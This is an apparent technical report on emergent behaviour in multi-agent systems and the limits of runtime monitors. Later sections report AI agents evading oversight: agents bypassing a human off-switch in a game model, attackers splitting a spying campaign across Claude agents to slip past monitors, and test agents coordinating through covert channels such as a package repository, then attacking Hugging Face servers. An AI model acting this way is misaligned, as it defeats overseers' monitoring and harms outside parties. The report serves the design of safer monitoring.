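Another approach compares verdicts on the agents with a verdict on the group. Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, write $\pi_i$ for the policy by which agent *i* chooses its actions, and $\mathcal{F}$ for a specification that is either met or broken. A property is emergent if

$$\mathcal{F}(\pi_1 \otimes \cdots \otimes \pi_N) \neq \mathcal{F}(\pi_1) \wedge \cdots \wedge \mathcal{F}(\pi_N),$$

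where $\otimes$ combines the agents into a system. Typically, each agent meets the specification alone and the group breaks it.

Altmann and colleagues trace this to how people build such systems. Designers have a global specification $\mathcal{F}^*$ in mind, but they must give each agent a local version that uses only the information available to that agent. Together, the local versions form $\hat{\mathcal{F}}$, which only approximates $\mathcal{F}^*$. Emergence occurs when the group satisfies $\hat{\mathcal{F}}$ but violates $\mathcal{F}^*$.

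Altmann and colleagues tested agents in two simulated environments. In one, two agents start on opposite sides of a narrow gap and must pass through it to reach targets on the other side. Each agent loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for reaching a target. A learning agent observes its own position and that of the nearest target, but not the other agent. The shortest route is best for either agent alone, but it sends both into the same gap. The researchers trained the agents separately and then ran them together, as a factory might do with robots from different vendors. Performance fell noticeably, and some runs failed in ways they call potentially safety-critical. The same happened with agents that planned their routes instead of learning them.

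This definition is the most useful for a monitor, because the monitor only has to check $\mathcal{F}^*$ on the events of the whole group. Checking the local specifications as well helps to find the cause. If an agent broke its own specification, the fault is probably in that agent, and if none did, the fault is in how the designers divided the task. However, $\mathcal{F}^*$ is hard to write down, and Altmann and colleagues concede that designers rarely have a perfect version of it.

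### Harmless emergence and harm without emergence

Suppose ten purchasing agents each have an account with a €900 limit, and their department's budget is €5,000. Without exchanging any messages, each agent spends €900, so the department spends €9,000. This group behaviour is harmful, but whether it is emergent depends on the definition. It is emergent if the group only has to break a limit that each agent alone stays within. It isn't if the group has to reach a state missing from the overlaid solo runs, because those already contain the state in which all ten agents have spent their limit. It also isn't if the result has to be hard to work out from the solo runs, because the total takes one multiplication.

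Here are the verdicts on this and four other cases:

| Case | Szabo and Teo | Freund and colleagues | Bedau | Altmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary purchase | emergent | no | no | no |
| Flocking on a finite grid | emergent | no | emergent | depends on the specification |
| Two agents in deadlock | depends on what a state records | no | no | emergent |
| Ten agents overspending | no | no | no | emergent |
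| Faulty payer that pays unprompted | no | no | no | no |

Luong also treats the deadlock as a case of emergence, but whether the subtraction classifies it that way depends on what a state records. If a state records only which files each agent has locked, overlaying the solo runs produces the deadlocked state, because each agent locks its first file when it runs alone. The deadlock is then not emergent. If a state also records whether an agent is waiting, the deadlock is emergent, because a lone agent never has to wait.

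An alarm triggered by emergence alone would therefore be a bad safety alarm. Under some definitions it would go off during ordinary purchases, and under all of them it would miss the faulty payer. Szabo and Teo count some emergence as beneficial, such as users adapting software to tasks its designer never intended. A company wants to know about unauthorised spending whether one agent or several caused it.

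### Why finite agents stay inside their joint machine

Engineers could try to cover all group behaviour, emergent or not, by describing each agent as a state machine and combining the machines. This works if four premises are true:

1. Each agent has finitely many states and does only what its description permits.
2. The number of agents is fixed.
3. Each channel between agents holds a limited number of messages from a finite set.
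4. The descriptions include every way in which the agents can affect each other, including through their environment.

A joint state lists the current state of every agent, every channel and the modelled environment. If each of these has finitely many possible states, there are finitely many joint states. The group starts in one of them, and each step that the descriptions permit leads to another. By induction, every run of the group, however long, is a path through this finite joint machine. Emergent behaviour can therefore fall outside the machine only if at least one of these premises is false.

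Ten agents with eight states each have 8<sup>10</sup> joint states, or about 1.07 billion. Channels add far more. If every agent can send messages directly to every other, there are 90 channels. A channel that holds at most three messages of four possible kinds has 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 possible contents, so the channels alone have 85<sup>90</sup> combinations, a number with 174 digits. If engineers simplify the descriptions to keep the machine small, the argument applies only if the simplified descriptions still permit everything the agents do.

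The argument also covers only which runs are possible, not how often they happen or how one run compares with another. The group can therefore still violate a hyperproperty even if the joint machine allows every run the group produces.

**Unbounded queues.** Brand and Zafiropulo showed in 1983 that two finite state machines can simulate any computer program if they communicate through queues with no length limit. The queue serves as memory. A machine can take a symbol from the front, change it if necessary and put it at the back, so one pass through the queue performs one step of a calculation on everything stored there. As a result, no algorithm can determine for every such pair of machines whether they will deadlock. The shared string in the example from Freund and colleagues is also unlimited memory. If the string could never exceed 20 letters, the two agents could produce only the ten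 sequences from "ab" to ten *a*s followed by ten *b*s, which form a finite and therefore regular language. Real queues have limits too, and engineers can keep the memory bounded by enforcing a small cap on queue length.

**A changing number of agents.** If an agent can start copies of itself, the number of agents is unpredictable. Each fixed number of agents gives a finite state machine, but there are infinitely many such machines to verify. In *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015) note that verifying them all is undecidable in general, citing a 1986 result by Apt and Kozen. They solve a restricted version of the problem for swarms of identical robots. They call a property emergent if, for some threshold *t*, every swarm of at least *t* robots satisfies it.

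Their method tracks only the few robots that the property refers to individually. For the others, it records which states are occupied but not by how many robots, so the model stays finite however large the swarm is. The method uses this model to calculate a swarm size beyond which adding robots cannot change whether $\varphi$ is true. An ordinary model checker then has to check only one swarm of that size.

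Kouvaros and Lomuscio applied this to a protocol meant to gather robots into a group. A robot turns around if too few of its neighbours can still detect a robot it has lost contact with, makes a random 90-degree turn if it gains neighbours, and otherwise moves forward. They checked whether every robot knows that all the robots will eventually become permanently connected. On a 5 × 5 grid, the calculated number was 16. The property fails with 16 robots, so it also fails for every larger swarm, which simulations could not have established, however many were run.

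The method assumes that the robots are copies of one small state machine, though Kouvaros and Lomuscio say it can handle a finite number of different types. It would work for a purchasing system with any number of identical three-state payers. Language-model agents that write new instructions for each agent they start are much harder to fit into a fixed list of types. A simpler safeguard is to cap the number of agents and have the monitor flag any excess.

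A language-model agent can keep its conversation history and write notes for later use. Its memory is finite, but each state in an eight-state description covers an enormous number of different memories. Suppose the approver reads a note saying that the manager has already cleared all of Ann's orders. The machine is in *requested* with or without the note, but the note may change what the approver does. If software enforces the sequence of request, approval and payment, the agent's notes can't cause events that the machine doesn't allow. They can still change which orders it approves and what it writes to the other agents.

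**Unmodelled media.** Agents can also affect each other through a medium that nobody thought of as a channel. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes a UK AI Security Institute report on tests of Anthropic's model Mythos 5. Instances of the model coordinated with agents in other test runs through public code repositories and used GitHub accounts that other agents had created. In the 2026 Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents built a message board out of filenames.

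A hidden message does not always take the group outside its joint machine. It does if the payer's description says that it pays only after a message from the approver, but the payer instead acts on a note from the requester in a shared folder. If two bidding agents are each free to bid any amount and use the folder to agree on a high price, every run stays inside the joint machine, because the joint machine of two independent bidders already includes every pair of bids. Their agreement can be detected only from the relation between their bids over many runs.

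Unmodelled media seem the hardest of these problems to fix. Engineers can limit a queue or count agents, but they cannot easily list every place where one agent can leave a trace that another can find. Altmann and colleagues point out that the environment can be modelled as one more agent, but engineers would still have to know which parts of it to include.

### Safety properties that do not compose

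A property composes if a group has it whenever all its members do. Anderson, who works at the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that safety properties often fail to compose. A group of agents may lack a safety property that every member has. It may also have dangerous capabilities that no individual member has.

For the first half of this claim, Anderson cites *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026), a paper on corrigibility. A corrigible agent allows people to oversee it and switch it off. In the paper's model, an agent can act, wait for a human decision or switch itself off. It is individually corrigible if waiting is at least as good as its other options when all the other agents are off.

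In their example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and a marketing manager can stop any campaign whose agent waits. Each agent expects its own campaign to make a profit of 0.48 if run alone and the other's to lose 0.48, with considerable uncertainty about both. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40/60. The manager knows the true profits but sometimes makes mistakes. Agent 1 expects these payoffs:

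| Agent 1 | Agent 2 is off | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| acts | 0.48 | **0.41** | **−0.10** |
| waits | **0.49** | 0.39 | −0.18 |
| is off | 0 | 0.01 | −0.48 |

Each agent prefers to wait when the other is off, so each is corrigible on its own. But when both are on and agent 2 waits, agent 1 does better by acting, because waiting would let the manager run only agent 2's campaign, which agent 1 expects to lose money. Once agent 1 acts, agent 2 also does better by acting (0.10 against 0.03). The only stable pair of pure strategies is for both to bypass the manager.

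The margins in this example are narrow, since a lone agent would be incorrigible if its expected profit were above 0.5. Agrawal and colleagues say they found the same failure with many other ways of combining the two payoffs, but they leave most of those results to a longer version of the paper. They do prove that corrigibility composes when the joint payoff is the sum of the separate ones. Each agent's choice then adds the same amount whatever the other does, so the other agent's presence gives it no new reason to act early.

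The evidence on dangerous capabilities is less settled. Anderson describes a hacking group that got past monitoring by using Anthropic's Claude to split a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks and pass them to separate Claude agents. He also cites Makins and colleagues, who showed that monitors fail against this kind of attack when they read each agent's activity separately. But he also reports results from Anthropic in which a coordinated swarm found about as many software vulnerabilities as independent agents did for the same amount of generated text. He calls some of his claims about the Hugging Face incident "somewhat speculative" because many details were unknown when he wrote.

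Suppose one agent knows the first half of a bank password and another knows the second half. Together they can open the account, a forbidden capability that neither has alone. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that this pattern requires only three capabilities, two of which are jointly needed for the third. It also points out that a diagram with arrows only between pairs of capabilities can't represent the pattern, because opening the account depends on both halves at once.

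Certifying agents individually does not solve this. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) gives a short proof, which the passwords can illustrate. Suppose agents $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ hold the first halves of two different passwords, and $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ hold the matching second halves. The pairs $\alpha_1, \beta_2$ and $\alpha_2, \beta_1$ are safe because their halves don't match, so all four agents should be certified. But $\alpha_1$ and $\beta_1$ are then both certified, and they can open an account together. A stricter test could exclude every agent with half a password, but it would also rule out the safe pairs.

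*Safety is Non-Compositional* goes too far in concluding that no architecture that validates components individually and then combines them has a formal guarantee of safety. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) proves that finite-state monitors compose if no two of them read the same events. Each monitor can then enforce its own rule without interfering with the others. For example, one could limit requests per day while another limits payments per day. But monitors divided in this way can't enforce the rule that approval must come before payment. If monitors share events, proving that they work together can take exponential time.

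All of these failures can happen inside a finite joint machine. The advertising example has only nine combinations of choices, and a model checker could find the matching password halves by examining the agents together. Engineers can therefore detect such failures by checking or monitoring the whole group, if they have access to all of it. *Pandora's Toolbox* similarly argues that when a forbidden task is divided among several agents, a monitor that read every agent's context would reduce the problem to that of a single agent. In practice, however, the agents may belong to different companies, each with its own safeguards.

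## What a monitor can decide from a finite run

Suppose the company records everything its purchasing agents do in one log. A monitor that reads this log can catch many deviations that nobody anticipated, but for some rules it could read forever without reaching a verdict.

### Flagging the first deviation

Let $P$ be the set of permitted runs. Detection at the first deviation needs three premises:

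1. $P$ is prefix-closed, meaning that every beginning of a permitted run is itself permitted.
2. The monitor can decide whether any given finite sequence belongs to $P$.
3. Every event reaches the monitor, in the order in which it happened.

The monitor then flags every run as soon as it leaves $P$. Suppose a run $e_1 e_2 \ldots e_n$ is not in $P$. The empty run is in $P$ because it is a beginning of every permitted run, so there is a first event $e_k$ for which $e_1 \ldots e_k$ is not in $P$. The monitor tests the run after each event, so it accepts the run up to $e_{k-1}$ and flags $e_k$. No continuation can bring the run back into $P$, since premise 1 would then put $e_1 \ldots e_k$ in $P$ too, so the flag is final. The monitor never flags a run that stays in $P$.

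This argument holds whatever caused the deviation. The monitor flags the second payment in "r a p p" whether it came from a network fault, a bug or a language model that misread a message. The engineers need a description of the permitted runs, but not a model of the agents or a list of what might go wrong.

Each premise can fail, with different results.

**The permitted runs are not prefix-closed.** If the engineers permit only completed purchases, $(rap)^*$, then "r" is not a permitted run, and the monitor flags every purchase at its first event. They can fix this by having the monitor test whether the run so far is a prefix of a permitted run. For a finite state machine, this only requires computing in advance which states can reach an accepting state. For richer specifications, there may be no algorithm for this test, even if membership in $P$ is easy to test. For example, it is easy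 to check a record of a program running until it halts, but no algorithm can tell for every program whether such a record exists.

**A monitor can make mistakes because it cannot decide whether a run obeys the rule.** A monitor that uses a finite table has this problem with the uncapped payments rule, and adding a counter solves it. More memory does not help with a rule such as "the justification must be reasonable", because no program can decide it exactly.

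**Events go missing or arrive out of order.** If the log loses the approval from "r a p", the monitor receives "r p" and raises a false alarm. If it loses the second payment from "r a p p", the monitor misses a real violation.

Even if all three premises are true, the monitor's usefulness depends on the choice of $P$. If $P$ is too narrow, harmless behaviour sets off alarms. Suppose the company makes 200 purchases a day, and in one purchase out of 100 an impatient requester asks twice before the approval arrives. A monitor built from the purchasing machine then raises two false alarms a day. The first puts the monitor in its *flagged* state, which has no exit, so a real duplicate payment an hour later raises no new alarm unless someone has reset the monitor. Starting a fresh copy for each order limits this problem. If $P$ is too wide, the monitor misses violations. In either case, it accepts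 everything inside $P$, including the split order and the inattentive approver's approvals.

### Verdicts on runs that have not ended

Some rules are about what must eventually happen, and engineers usually write them in linear temporal logic (LTL), whose formulas describe infinite runs. A monitor has only the beginning of such a run. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, therefore gave the formulas three possible values on a finite beginning $u$:

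$$[u \models \varphi] = \begin{cases} \text{true} & \text{if every infinite continuation of } u \text{ satisfies } \varphi \\ \text{false} & \text{if every infinite continuation of } u \text{ violates } \varphi \\ \text{inconclusive} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A program can build the monitor from the formula, using a procedure summarised in *Towards Partial Monitoring* (Ferrando and Cardoso, 2021). It translates $\varphi$ and its negation into two automata for infinite runs and finds the states in each from which an infinite run can still be accepted. It then makes both automata deterministic and runs them side by side. The verdict is false once the automaton for $\varphi$ can no longer accept any continuation of the run, true once the automaton for the negation can no longer do so, and inconclusive until then. Bauer and colleagues show that the result is the smallest deterministic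 monitor for the formula and that it reaches each verdict as early as possible. The monitor can be exponentially larger than the formula, but formulas are usually short and their monitors typically have a handful of states, according to *Decentralized Asynchronous Crash-Resilient Runtime Verification* (Bonakdarpour, Fraigniaud and colleagues).

A property is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite beginning after which the verdict is false. "No payment without its own approval" is a safety property. A property is a co-safety property if every run that satisfies it has a finite beginning after which the verdict is true. "The payer pays at least once" is a co-safety property. Some properties are both, such as "the run starts with a request", which the first event decides.

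"Every request is eventually approved" is neither. In LTL it is $\Box(r \rightarrow \Diamond a)$, where $\Box$ means "always" and $\Diamond$ means "eventually". Take any finite beginning $u$, however good or bad it looks:

- If $u$ continues with approvals forever, every request has an approval after it, so the run satisfies the rule.
- If $u$ continues with requests forever, none of the new requests ever gets an approval, so the run violates the rule.

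A monitor checking that every request eventually gets a reply can never reach a verdict, because after any event the run could still continue in a way that meets the requirement or in a way that violates it. Even a three-year wait for a chair doesn't prove a violation, since the approver might still reply.

A deadline makes the rule checkable. Suppose the log also records a tick every hour, and the approver must respond before the 24th tick after a request. A violation is now a finite sequence, namely a request followed by 24 ticks with no approval among them. The new rule is a safety property, and its monitor needs only 26 states: one for when nothing is waiting, 24 for the number of ticks since the oldest unanswered request (0 to 23), and one for a violation. The ticks must come from a clock outside the purchasing agents. If the deadline were "within ten further events" and all the agents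 froze, no more events would occur and the monitor would never raise the alarm.

But the deadline changes the rule. An approval after 30 hours satisfies the original and breaks the new one. The company has to choose a limit long enough for a slow but honest approver and short enough for the alarm to be useful.

### Degrees of monitorability

Pnueli and Zaks proposed a widely used test of whether monitoring is worthwhile. A property is monitorable after a beginning $u$ of a run if some finite continuation of $u$ leads to a verdict of true or false. Ferrando and Cardoso distinguish an existential version, which requires such a continuation for at least one beginning, from a universal version, which requires one for every beginning.

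A rule can be monitorable in the existential sense but not in the universal one. Suppose every run must start with an event that sets the mode to "trial" or "live". A trial run must contain at least one payment, and payments must never stop in a live run. The monitor can return true at the first payment in a trial run. It can never return a verdict in a live run, because payments can always stop or resume later. The opening event "live" is called an ugly prefix because no finite continuation of it allows a verdict.

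Aceto and colleagues replace the yes-or-no question with a scale of guarantees. Their existential and universal readings of Pnueli and Zaks correspond to "informative" and "persistently informative" here:

| Guarantee | What the monitor must do | A rule that allows this but nothing stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | never give a wrong verdict | every request eventually gets an approval |
| Informative | reach a verdict on at least one run | the rule for trial and live runs |
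| Persistently informative | always have some possible verdict ahead | the approver never declines a request, and the payer eventually pays |
| Violation-complete | flag every run that breaks the rule | no payment without its own approval |
| Complete | flag every bad run and confirm every good one | any run is acceptable |

A monitor that never gives a verdict is sound for every rule, so soundness alone is a weak guarantee. The first-deviation result guarantees violation-completeness, which Aceto and colleagues show is possible exactly for safety properties. If runs can end at any time, almost no rule has a complete monitor. A complete monitor must give a verdict before the first event, because the empty run counts as a run. It can't retract that verdict, so it gives the same one to every run. Only rules that accept every run or reject every run can therefore have complete monitors. If all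 runs are infinite, a few more rules can have them, such as the one about the first event.

The third rule in the table shows that a monitor can miss violations of a rule even when the rule is "monitorable". If the approver ever declines a request, the monitor returns false. But if the approver declines nothing and the payer never pays, the run violates the rule and the monitor never flags it. The rule is monitorable under the definition of Pnueli and Zaks but not under stricter definitions that Aceto and colleagues compare it with. A company buying a monitoring tool should therefore ask whether the tool flags every violation of the company's rules or only some.

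Most research on runtime verification excludes rules that can lead to an ugly prefix. Ferrando and Cardoso argue that this discards useful checks, and propose partial monitors that run only while a verdict is still possible. A monitor can shut down once no state with a verdict of true or false is reachable from its current state, which a search through its states can determine. In their example, a monitor checks that a rover inspecting a nuclear facility does not stay in areas of high radiation. Memory and computing power are scarce on such a rover, so running a monitor that can no longer reach a verdict wastes resources.

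The purchasing monitor uses almost no memory, so saving resources is a weak reason to shut it down. The monitor's report that it has stopped is more useful. Without that report, an operator could see months of "inconclusive" during live runs and assume the rule was still being checked. An operator who sees the report could replace the unbounded requirement with a deadline, such as at least one payment a week.

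### Rules that compare runs

The rule that approval must not depend on who asks is a hyperproperty, so the monitor needs a collection of runs. The collection can grow as existing runs get longer and new ones begin.

If the system approves Ann's request for a chair and refuses Ben's request for the same chair, the rule is permanently violated, because no later run can remove this pair from the collection. The monitor can never return true, however, because the next two requests may get different decisions.

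The weaker version of the rule requires every run to have a match, which is another run with a different requester, the same contents and the same decision. Suppose the approver has approved a chair for Ann but declined the same request from Ben 50 times. The rule may still be true, because Ben's 51st request may be approved. Even if every run so far has a match, a later run may not. The monitor therefore can't decide whether the rule is true or false. It could estimate how likely 50 refusals in a row would be under equal treatment, but that is a statistical judgement.

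Stucki and colleagues prove exactly when this happens for rules of the form $\forall \pi\, \exists \pi'.\, \Box F$. Such a rule requires every run $\pi$ to have a partner $\pi'$ so that, at every position, the events of the two runs stand in the relation $F$. The rule is non-monitorable if and only if $F$ meets two conditions:

- Every event has at least one possible partner. Otherwise, a single run containing an event with no possible partner would refute the rule.
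- Some event is not its own partner. Otherwise, every run would be its own match and the rule would always be true.

In purchasing, $F$ holds when two events have different requesters and are otherwise the same. Every event has a possible partner, since Ben could have made any request that Ann made, and no event is its own partner. The rule is therefore non-monitorable.

The proof gives two ways to complete any finite collection of runs. The first adds every possible run, so every run has a match and the rule is true. The second extends all the observed runs to the same length, gives each the same next event, such as a request from Ann for a chair, and adds no further runs. No run then has a request from anyone but Ann in that position, so the rule is false. A monitor cannot justify either verdict while both completions are possible.

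A monitor that treats the system as a black box can't exclude the second completion, even if it looks far-fetched. A gray-box monitor has some information about which runs the system can produce, and its verdict has to be right only for those runs. Suppose an analysis of the approver's code shows that it declines every order from Ben above €500. A single run in which Ann gets approval for an €800 order then refutes the weaker rule, because the analysis has ruled out the matching run for Ben.

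Stucki and colleagues built such a monitor for a privacy rule that requires a program collecting data from several independent sources to collect only the data it uses. The monitor gathers candidate runs during operation and passes them to a tool that analyses the possible paths through the program. Its verdicts are sound, but it may return "inconclusive" when the analysis is too imprecise. Some imprecision is unavoidable because there is often no algorithm that can answer exact questions about what a program can do. The analysis also suits a language-model approver poorly, because the approver's decisions don't correspond to readable branches in code. It is better suited to the ordinary software around the model.

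### What repeated runs add

Several runs can also reveal what a system is able to do in a given state, not just what it did in one run. Achilleos, Francalanza and Xuereb study rules about such abilities in *If At First You Don't Succeed* (2023, revised 2025). In one of their examples, a server breaks the rule if its first action could be either receiving a query or closing the connection. A single run shows only one first action, so refuting the rule takes two runs, one that starts with a query and one that starts with a close.

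Rules about what can happen after the first event are harder to refute from finite runs. Under another rule, a server that can answer a query it has just received must not also be able to allocate more memory at that point. Suppose the monitor observes two runs, "receive, answer" and "receive, allocate". These don't refute the rule on their own, because receiving a query may have led to a different internal state each time, with only one of the two actions available in each. If engineers know that receiving is deterministic, meaning that it always leads from the same state to equivalent states, the two runs do refute the rule.

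The monitor of Achilleos and colleagues watches a run until it reaches behaviour that might contribute to a violation, then adds that run to a stored history. A proof system checks whether the history is enough to establish a violation, using what the engineers have declared deterministic. If not, the monitor collects another run. The method identifies exactly which rules can be monitored this way, and the number of runs needed can be worked out from the structure of the rule's formula.

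The stored runs must start in the same state. This is a reasonable assumption for a server that can be restarted, but a language-model approver may carry notes from one order to the next. If it approves a request on Monday and declines the same request on Tuesday, its notes may have changed. To test whether it could have made either decision in the same state, the company would have to restore the notes and conversation history before each repetition. Sampling could still make the decisions differ, but the difference would then be evidence that the approver can make either decision in that state.

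### Monitors that receive different parts of a run

So far, one monitor has received all the events in the correct order. In a distributed system, each event has to travel to the monitor, and messages can be late or lost. Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence*, prove that a monitor can't then have all of the following qualities:

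- It is sound, so it neither reports compliance during a violation nor reports a violation that did not happen.
- It is decisive, so it never answers "unknown".
- It is available, so it always answers by its deadline.

The theorem applies when proof of a violation needs events from at least two agents and an adversary can suppress messages. In the example of the department with a €5,000 budget, the monitor has received reports of five agents spending €900 each, €4,500 in total, and nothing from a sixth. The sixth agent may have spent nothing, or it may have spent €900, taking the total to €5,400, and an adversary blocked its report. The monitor has the same information in both cases, so it must give the same answer at the deadline. "Within budget" and "over budget" would each be wrong in one of the cases, so the monitor must answer "unknown".

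The monitor can avoid this if it has no deadline and can wait, or if message delays have a known limit, because silence beyond that limit shows that something is wrong. An "over budget" verdict remains reliable despite lost messages, since a missing report could only add to the total. A "payment without approval" verdict does not, because a lost approval makes a proper payment look like a violation. Kekatos and colleagues limit the theorem to rules like the budget, where further events cannot undo the proof of a violation.

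Another design puts a monitor next to each agent and lets the monitors exchange information, which avoids sending every event to one place. If the monitors can crash and there is no limit on delays, none of them can safely wait for another. They may have to give verdicts based on different parts of the run, and someone must combine the verdicts into a judgement. *On the Number of Opinions Needed for Fault-Tolerant Run-Time Monitoring* (Fraigniaud, Rajsbaum and Travers, 2014) studies how many different verdict values the monitors need.

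They use the election of a leader as an example. Suppose purchasing agents must agree on which of them is the payer, and the agent they name must be among those that have reported. Reports arrive one by one:

| Reports so far | Does the group satisfy the rule? | Verdict of the newest monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 names agent 2 | no, agent 2 has not reported | orange |
| Agent 2 also names agent 2 | yes | green |
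| Agent 3 names agent 3 | no, the agents disagree | red |

Each monitor writes down its agent's choice, reads what the others have written so far and picks a colour. Green means everyone agrees on an agent that has reported, orange means everyone agrees on an agent that has not reported, and red means they disagree. The group satisfies the rule if at least one verdict is green and none is red. Fraigniaud and colleagues prove that no scheme with only two possible verdicts works for this rule, however the verdicts are combined.

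The answer in the table changes with each report, from no to yes and back to no. The rule's alternation number is the length of the longest such series, which is 3 here. For every $k$ up to the number of monitors, some rule with alternation number $k$ needs at least $k$ verdict values, and $k + 1$ values are always enough.

Bonakdarpour and colleagues extended this from single snapshots to rules about whole runs in LTL. They started from a logic with four values: true, false, presumably true and presumably false. One central monitor can use it to check that a request gets an acknowledgement and that no acknowledgement comes before the request. With two such pairs of events and two unreliable monitors, four values are no longer enough. A monitor that has recorded an acknowledgement but no request can't return "false", because the other monitor may have recorded the request. It also needs to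 distinguish this case from one in which it has recorded only a request. If $k$ is the number of times a formula's value can change as information arrives, some formulas need at least $k + 1$ values, and $2\lceil k/2 \rceil + 4$ are always enough (five and eight for $k = 4$).

These models assume that the system does not change while the monitors communicate. Castañeda and Rodríguez drop this assumption in *Asynchronous Fault-Tolerant Language Decidability for Runtime Verification of Distributed Systems* (2025) and find that no number of verdict values is enough to monitor some rules. Their proof uses a shared memory cell that one process writes and another reads, but the same argument applies to purchasing. Suppose the approver's monitor records approvals and the payer's monitor records payments. In each round, the monitors exchange information, the two agents act, and the monitors exchange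 information again. In one run, the approval comes just before the payment, and in another it comes just after. Each monitor records the same event between the same two exchanges in both runs, so it stores identical information and must return the same verdicts, even though only the first run is acceptable.

If a rule requires approval before payment, a single monitor with the full log would immediately flag a violation, but asynchronous monitors that each see only part of the log cannot check the rule. Castañeda and Rodríguez prove that the same limit applies to every rule that depends on the real-time order of events at different processes, however the verdicts are interpreted.

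The impossibility depends on events carrying no evidence of their order. If the approver issues a signed token with each approval, and the payer's log entry must include the token, the payment event shows that the approval came first. Castañeda and Rodríguez similarly consider systems that attach timestamps to their responses. Monitors can then check many rules about order, but with a weaker guarantee. They may flag an acceptable run if they can produce another possible run of the same system that breaks the rule. For a company this may be good enough, since the alarm still reveals a real fault in the system. *Distributed Monitoring of Timed Properties* (2024) gives a sound and complete algorithm for rules about physical time, with monitors that communicate asynchronously and share no global clock. Castañeda and Rodríguez show that even with timestamps and relaxed definitions, monitors still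 can't decide whether a shared ledger will eventually show every record to everyone who reads it.

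## What a monitor can see

A signed token on each payment lets separate monitors check that approval came first, because the token adds a fact that the record lacked. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) gives the general condition under which a record contains enough facts to check a rule. The paper is about software that connects monitors to language-model agents, but the condition applies to any monitor.

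### When a record is sufficient

Two steps reduce each event before it reaches the monitor. The first selects fields, for example by keeping a payment's amount and dropping the bank details. The second converts the selected fields into the monitor's input, such as "above €1,000" or "not above €1,000" for the amount. Either step can discard an event. Together, the two steps form the observation function, written *obs*.

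Let *H* be the set of runs that can occur in a particular deployment, and let $b(\tau)$ be the correct answer for a run $\tau$ so far, such as "permitted" or "forbidden". The record is sufficient for *b* if

$$\text{for all } \tau, \tau' \in H:\quad obs(\tau) = obs(\tau') \Rightarrow b(\tau) = b(\tau').$$

In words, any two runs that look the same to the monitor must deserve the same answer. Ferrando proves that a monitor that is always right can exist if and only if this condition is true. The proof has two halves:

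- Suppose such a monitor exists. It receives only the record, so its answer is some function $\hat{b}$ of the record. If two runs have the same record, $\hat{b}$ gives them the same answer. Since the monitor is always right, that answer is correct for both, so the condition is true.
- Suppose the condition is true. For each possible record, pick any run in *H* that produces it and let $\hat{b}$ return the correct answer for that run. It doesn't matter which run we pick, because all runs with that record have the same correct answer. So $\hat{b}$ is always right.

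The second half does not provide a program for computing $\hat{b}$. Even when the record is sufficient, computing $\hat{b}$ may require a counter, or may be impossible for any algorithm.

The split order fails the condition because splitting the €2,400 purchase into three orders (*x*) leaves the same record as making three unrelated purchases (*y*), although only *x* is forbidden. By the first half of the proof, no monitor that reads only this record can classify both correctly.

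A faster processor, more memory or a better language model would only replace $\hat{b}$ with another function of the same record, and every such function returns the same answer for *x* and *y*. Random guessing does not help either, because a monitor that flags this record with probability *q* flags a share *q* of both the split orders and the honest ones.

Computing power helps when the distinction is in the record but hard to find. Suppose the log includes the justifications, and the three orders are for a motor, a frame and a control unit that fit together into one machine. A keyword search would probably miss the connection, but a capable language model might find it.

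A sufficient record can also be very small. In one of Ferrando's examples, the monitor can use a yes-or-no value instead of the credential that proves an approval, provided the value comes from trusted software that links the approval to the right task. A monitor for the weekly limit on orders from one supplier needs only the running total and whether a manager has signed. The software that supplies these values has to be reliable, and a language model's statement that an order has been approved is not evidence of approval.

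Discarding events can change the meaning of the events that remain. In Ferrando's tests, an approval counts as recent for six steps, and each event the monitor receives is one step. If a filter removes three of the seven events since an approval, the monitor counts only four steps and accepts the approval as recent.

### What it costs to refuse ambiguous cases

A monitor that can't distinguish a safe action from an unsafe one can refuse both. Ferrando measured the effect in a workflow that may send a report about an incident only after someone has approved that incident's report. The test contained eight attempts to send a report, six unsafe and two safe. A second monitor checked the content and destination of every report and stayed the same throughout, while the first monitor received three different views of the events:

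| What the first monitor received | Unsafe reports sent (of 6) | Safe reports blocked (of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals and reports, labelled by incident | 0 | 0 |
| The same events without the labels | 1 | 0 |
| Reports only | 0 | 2 |

Without the labels, the monitor treated an approval for incident A followed by a report on incident B as if both concerned the same incident, so the unsafe report went out. With no approvals in its record, the monitor blocked everything, including both legitimate reports. The sequences were scripted and involved no language model, so these numbers illustrate the condition but aren't a basis for predicting error rates in practice.

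In purchasing, most ambiguous cases are probably harmless, so refusing them all would mostly block honest orders. Suppose the log contains 500 sets of three small orders in a year, and 10 of them are split orders. Refusing every set stops the 10 split orders and 490 honest ones. Refusing half at random stops about 5 split orders and 245 honest ones. The company could instead have a person review each set, which would take about 83 hours a year at ten minutes per set. The reviewer can do better than the monitor by phoning the requester to ask what the orders are for, which adds information to the record.

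Engineers can also make a record sufficient by shrinking *H*. If the purchasing software let each requester place only one order a week, nobody could split an order within a week, so the monitor would not need to detect splitting. But if a bug lets a second order through, the monitor's output may be wrong with no sign of an error.

### A package repository that carried messages

In July 2026, OpenAI relied on an assumption of this kind when it tested its own models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether agents can exploit weaknesses in software. It started tens of thousands of agents in separate sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and intended them to work independently. The agents could install software from a shared package repository.

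Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 of these agents used the repository to communicate. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which studies the safety of AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. Between 8 and 13 July, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

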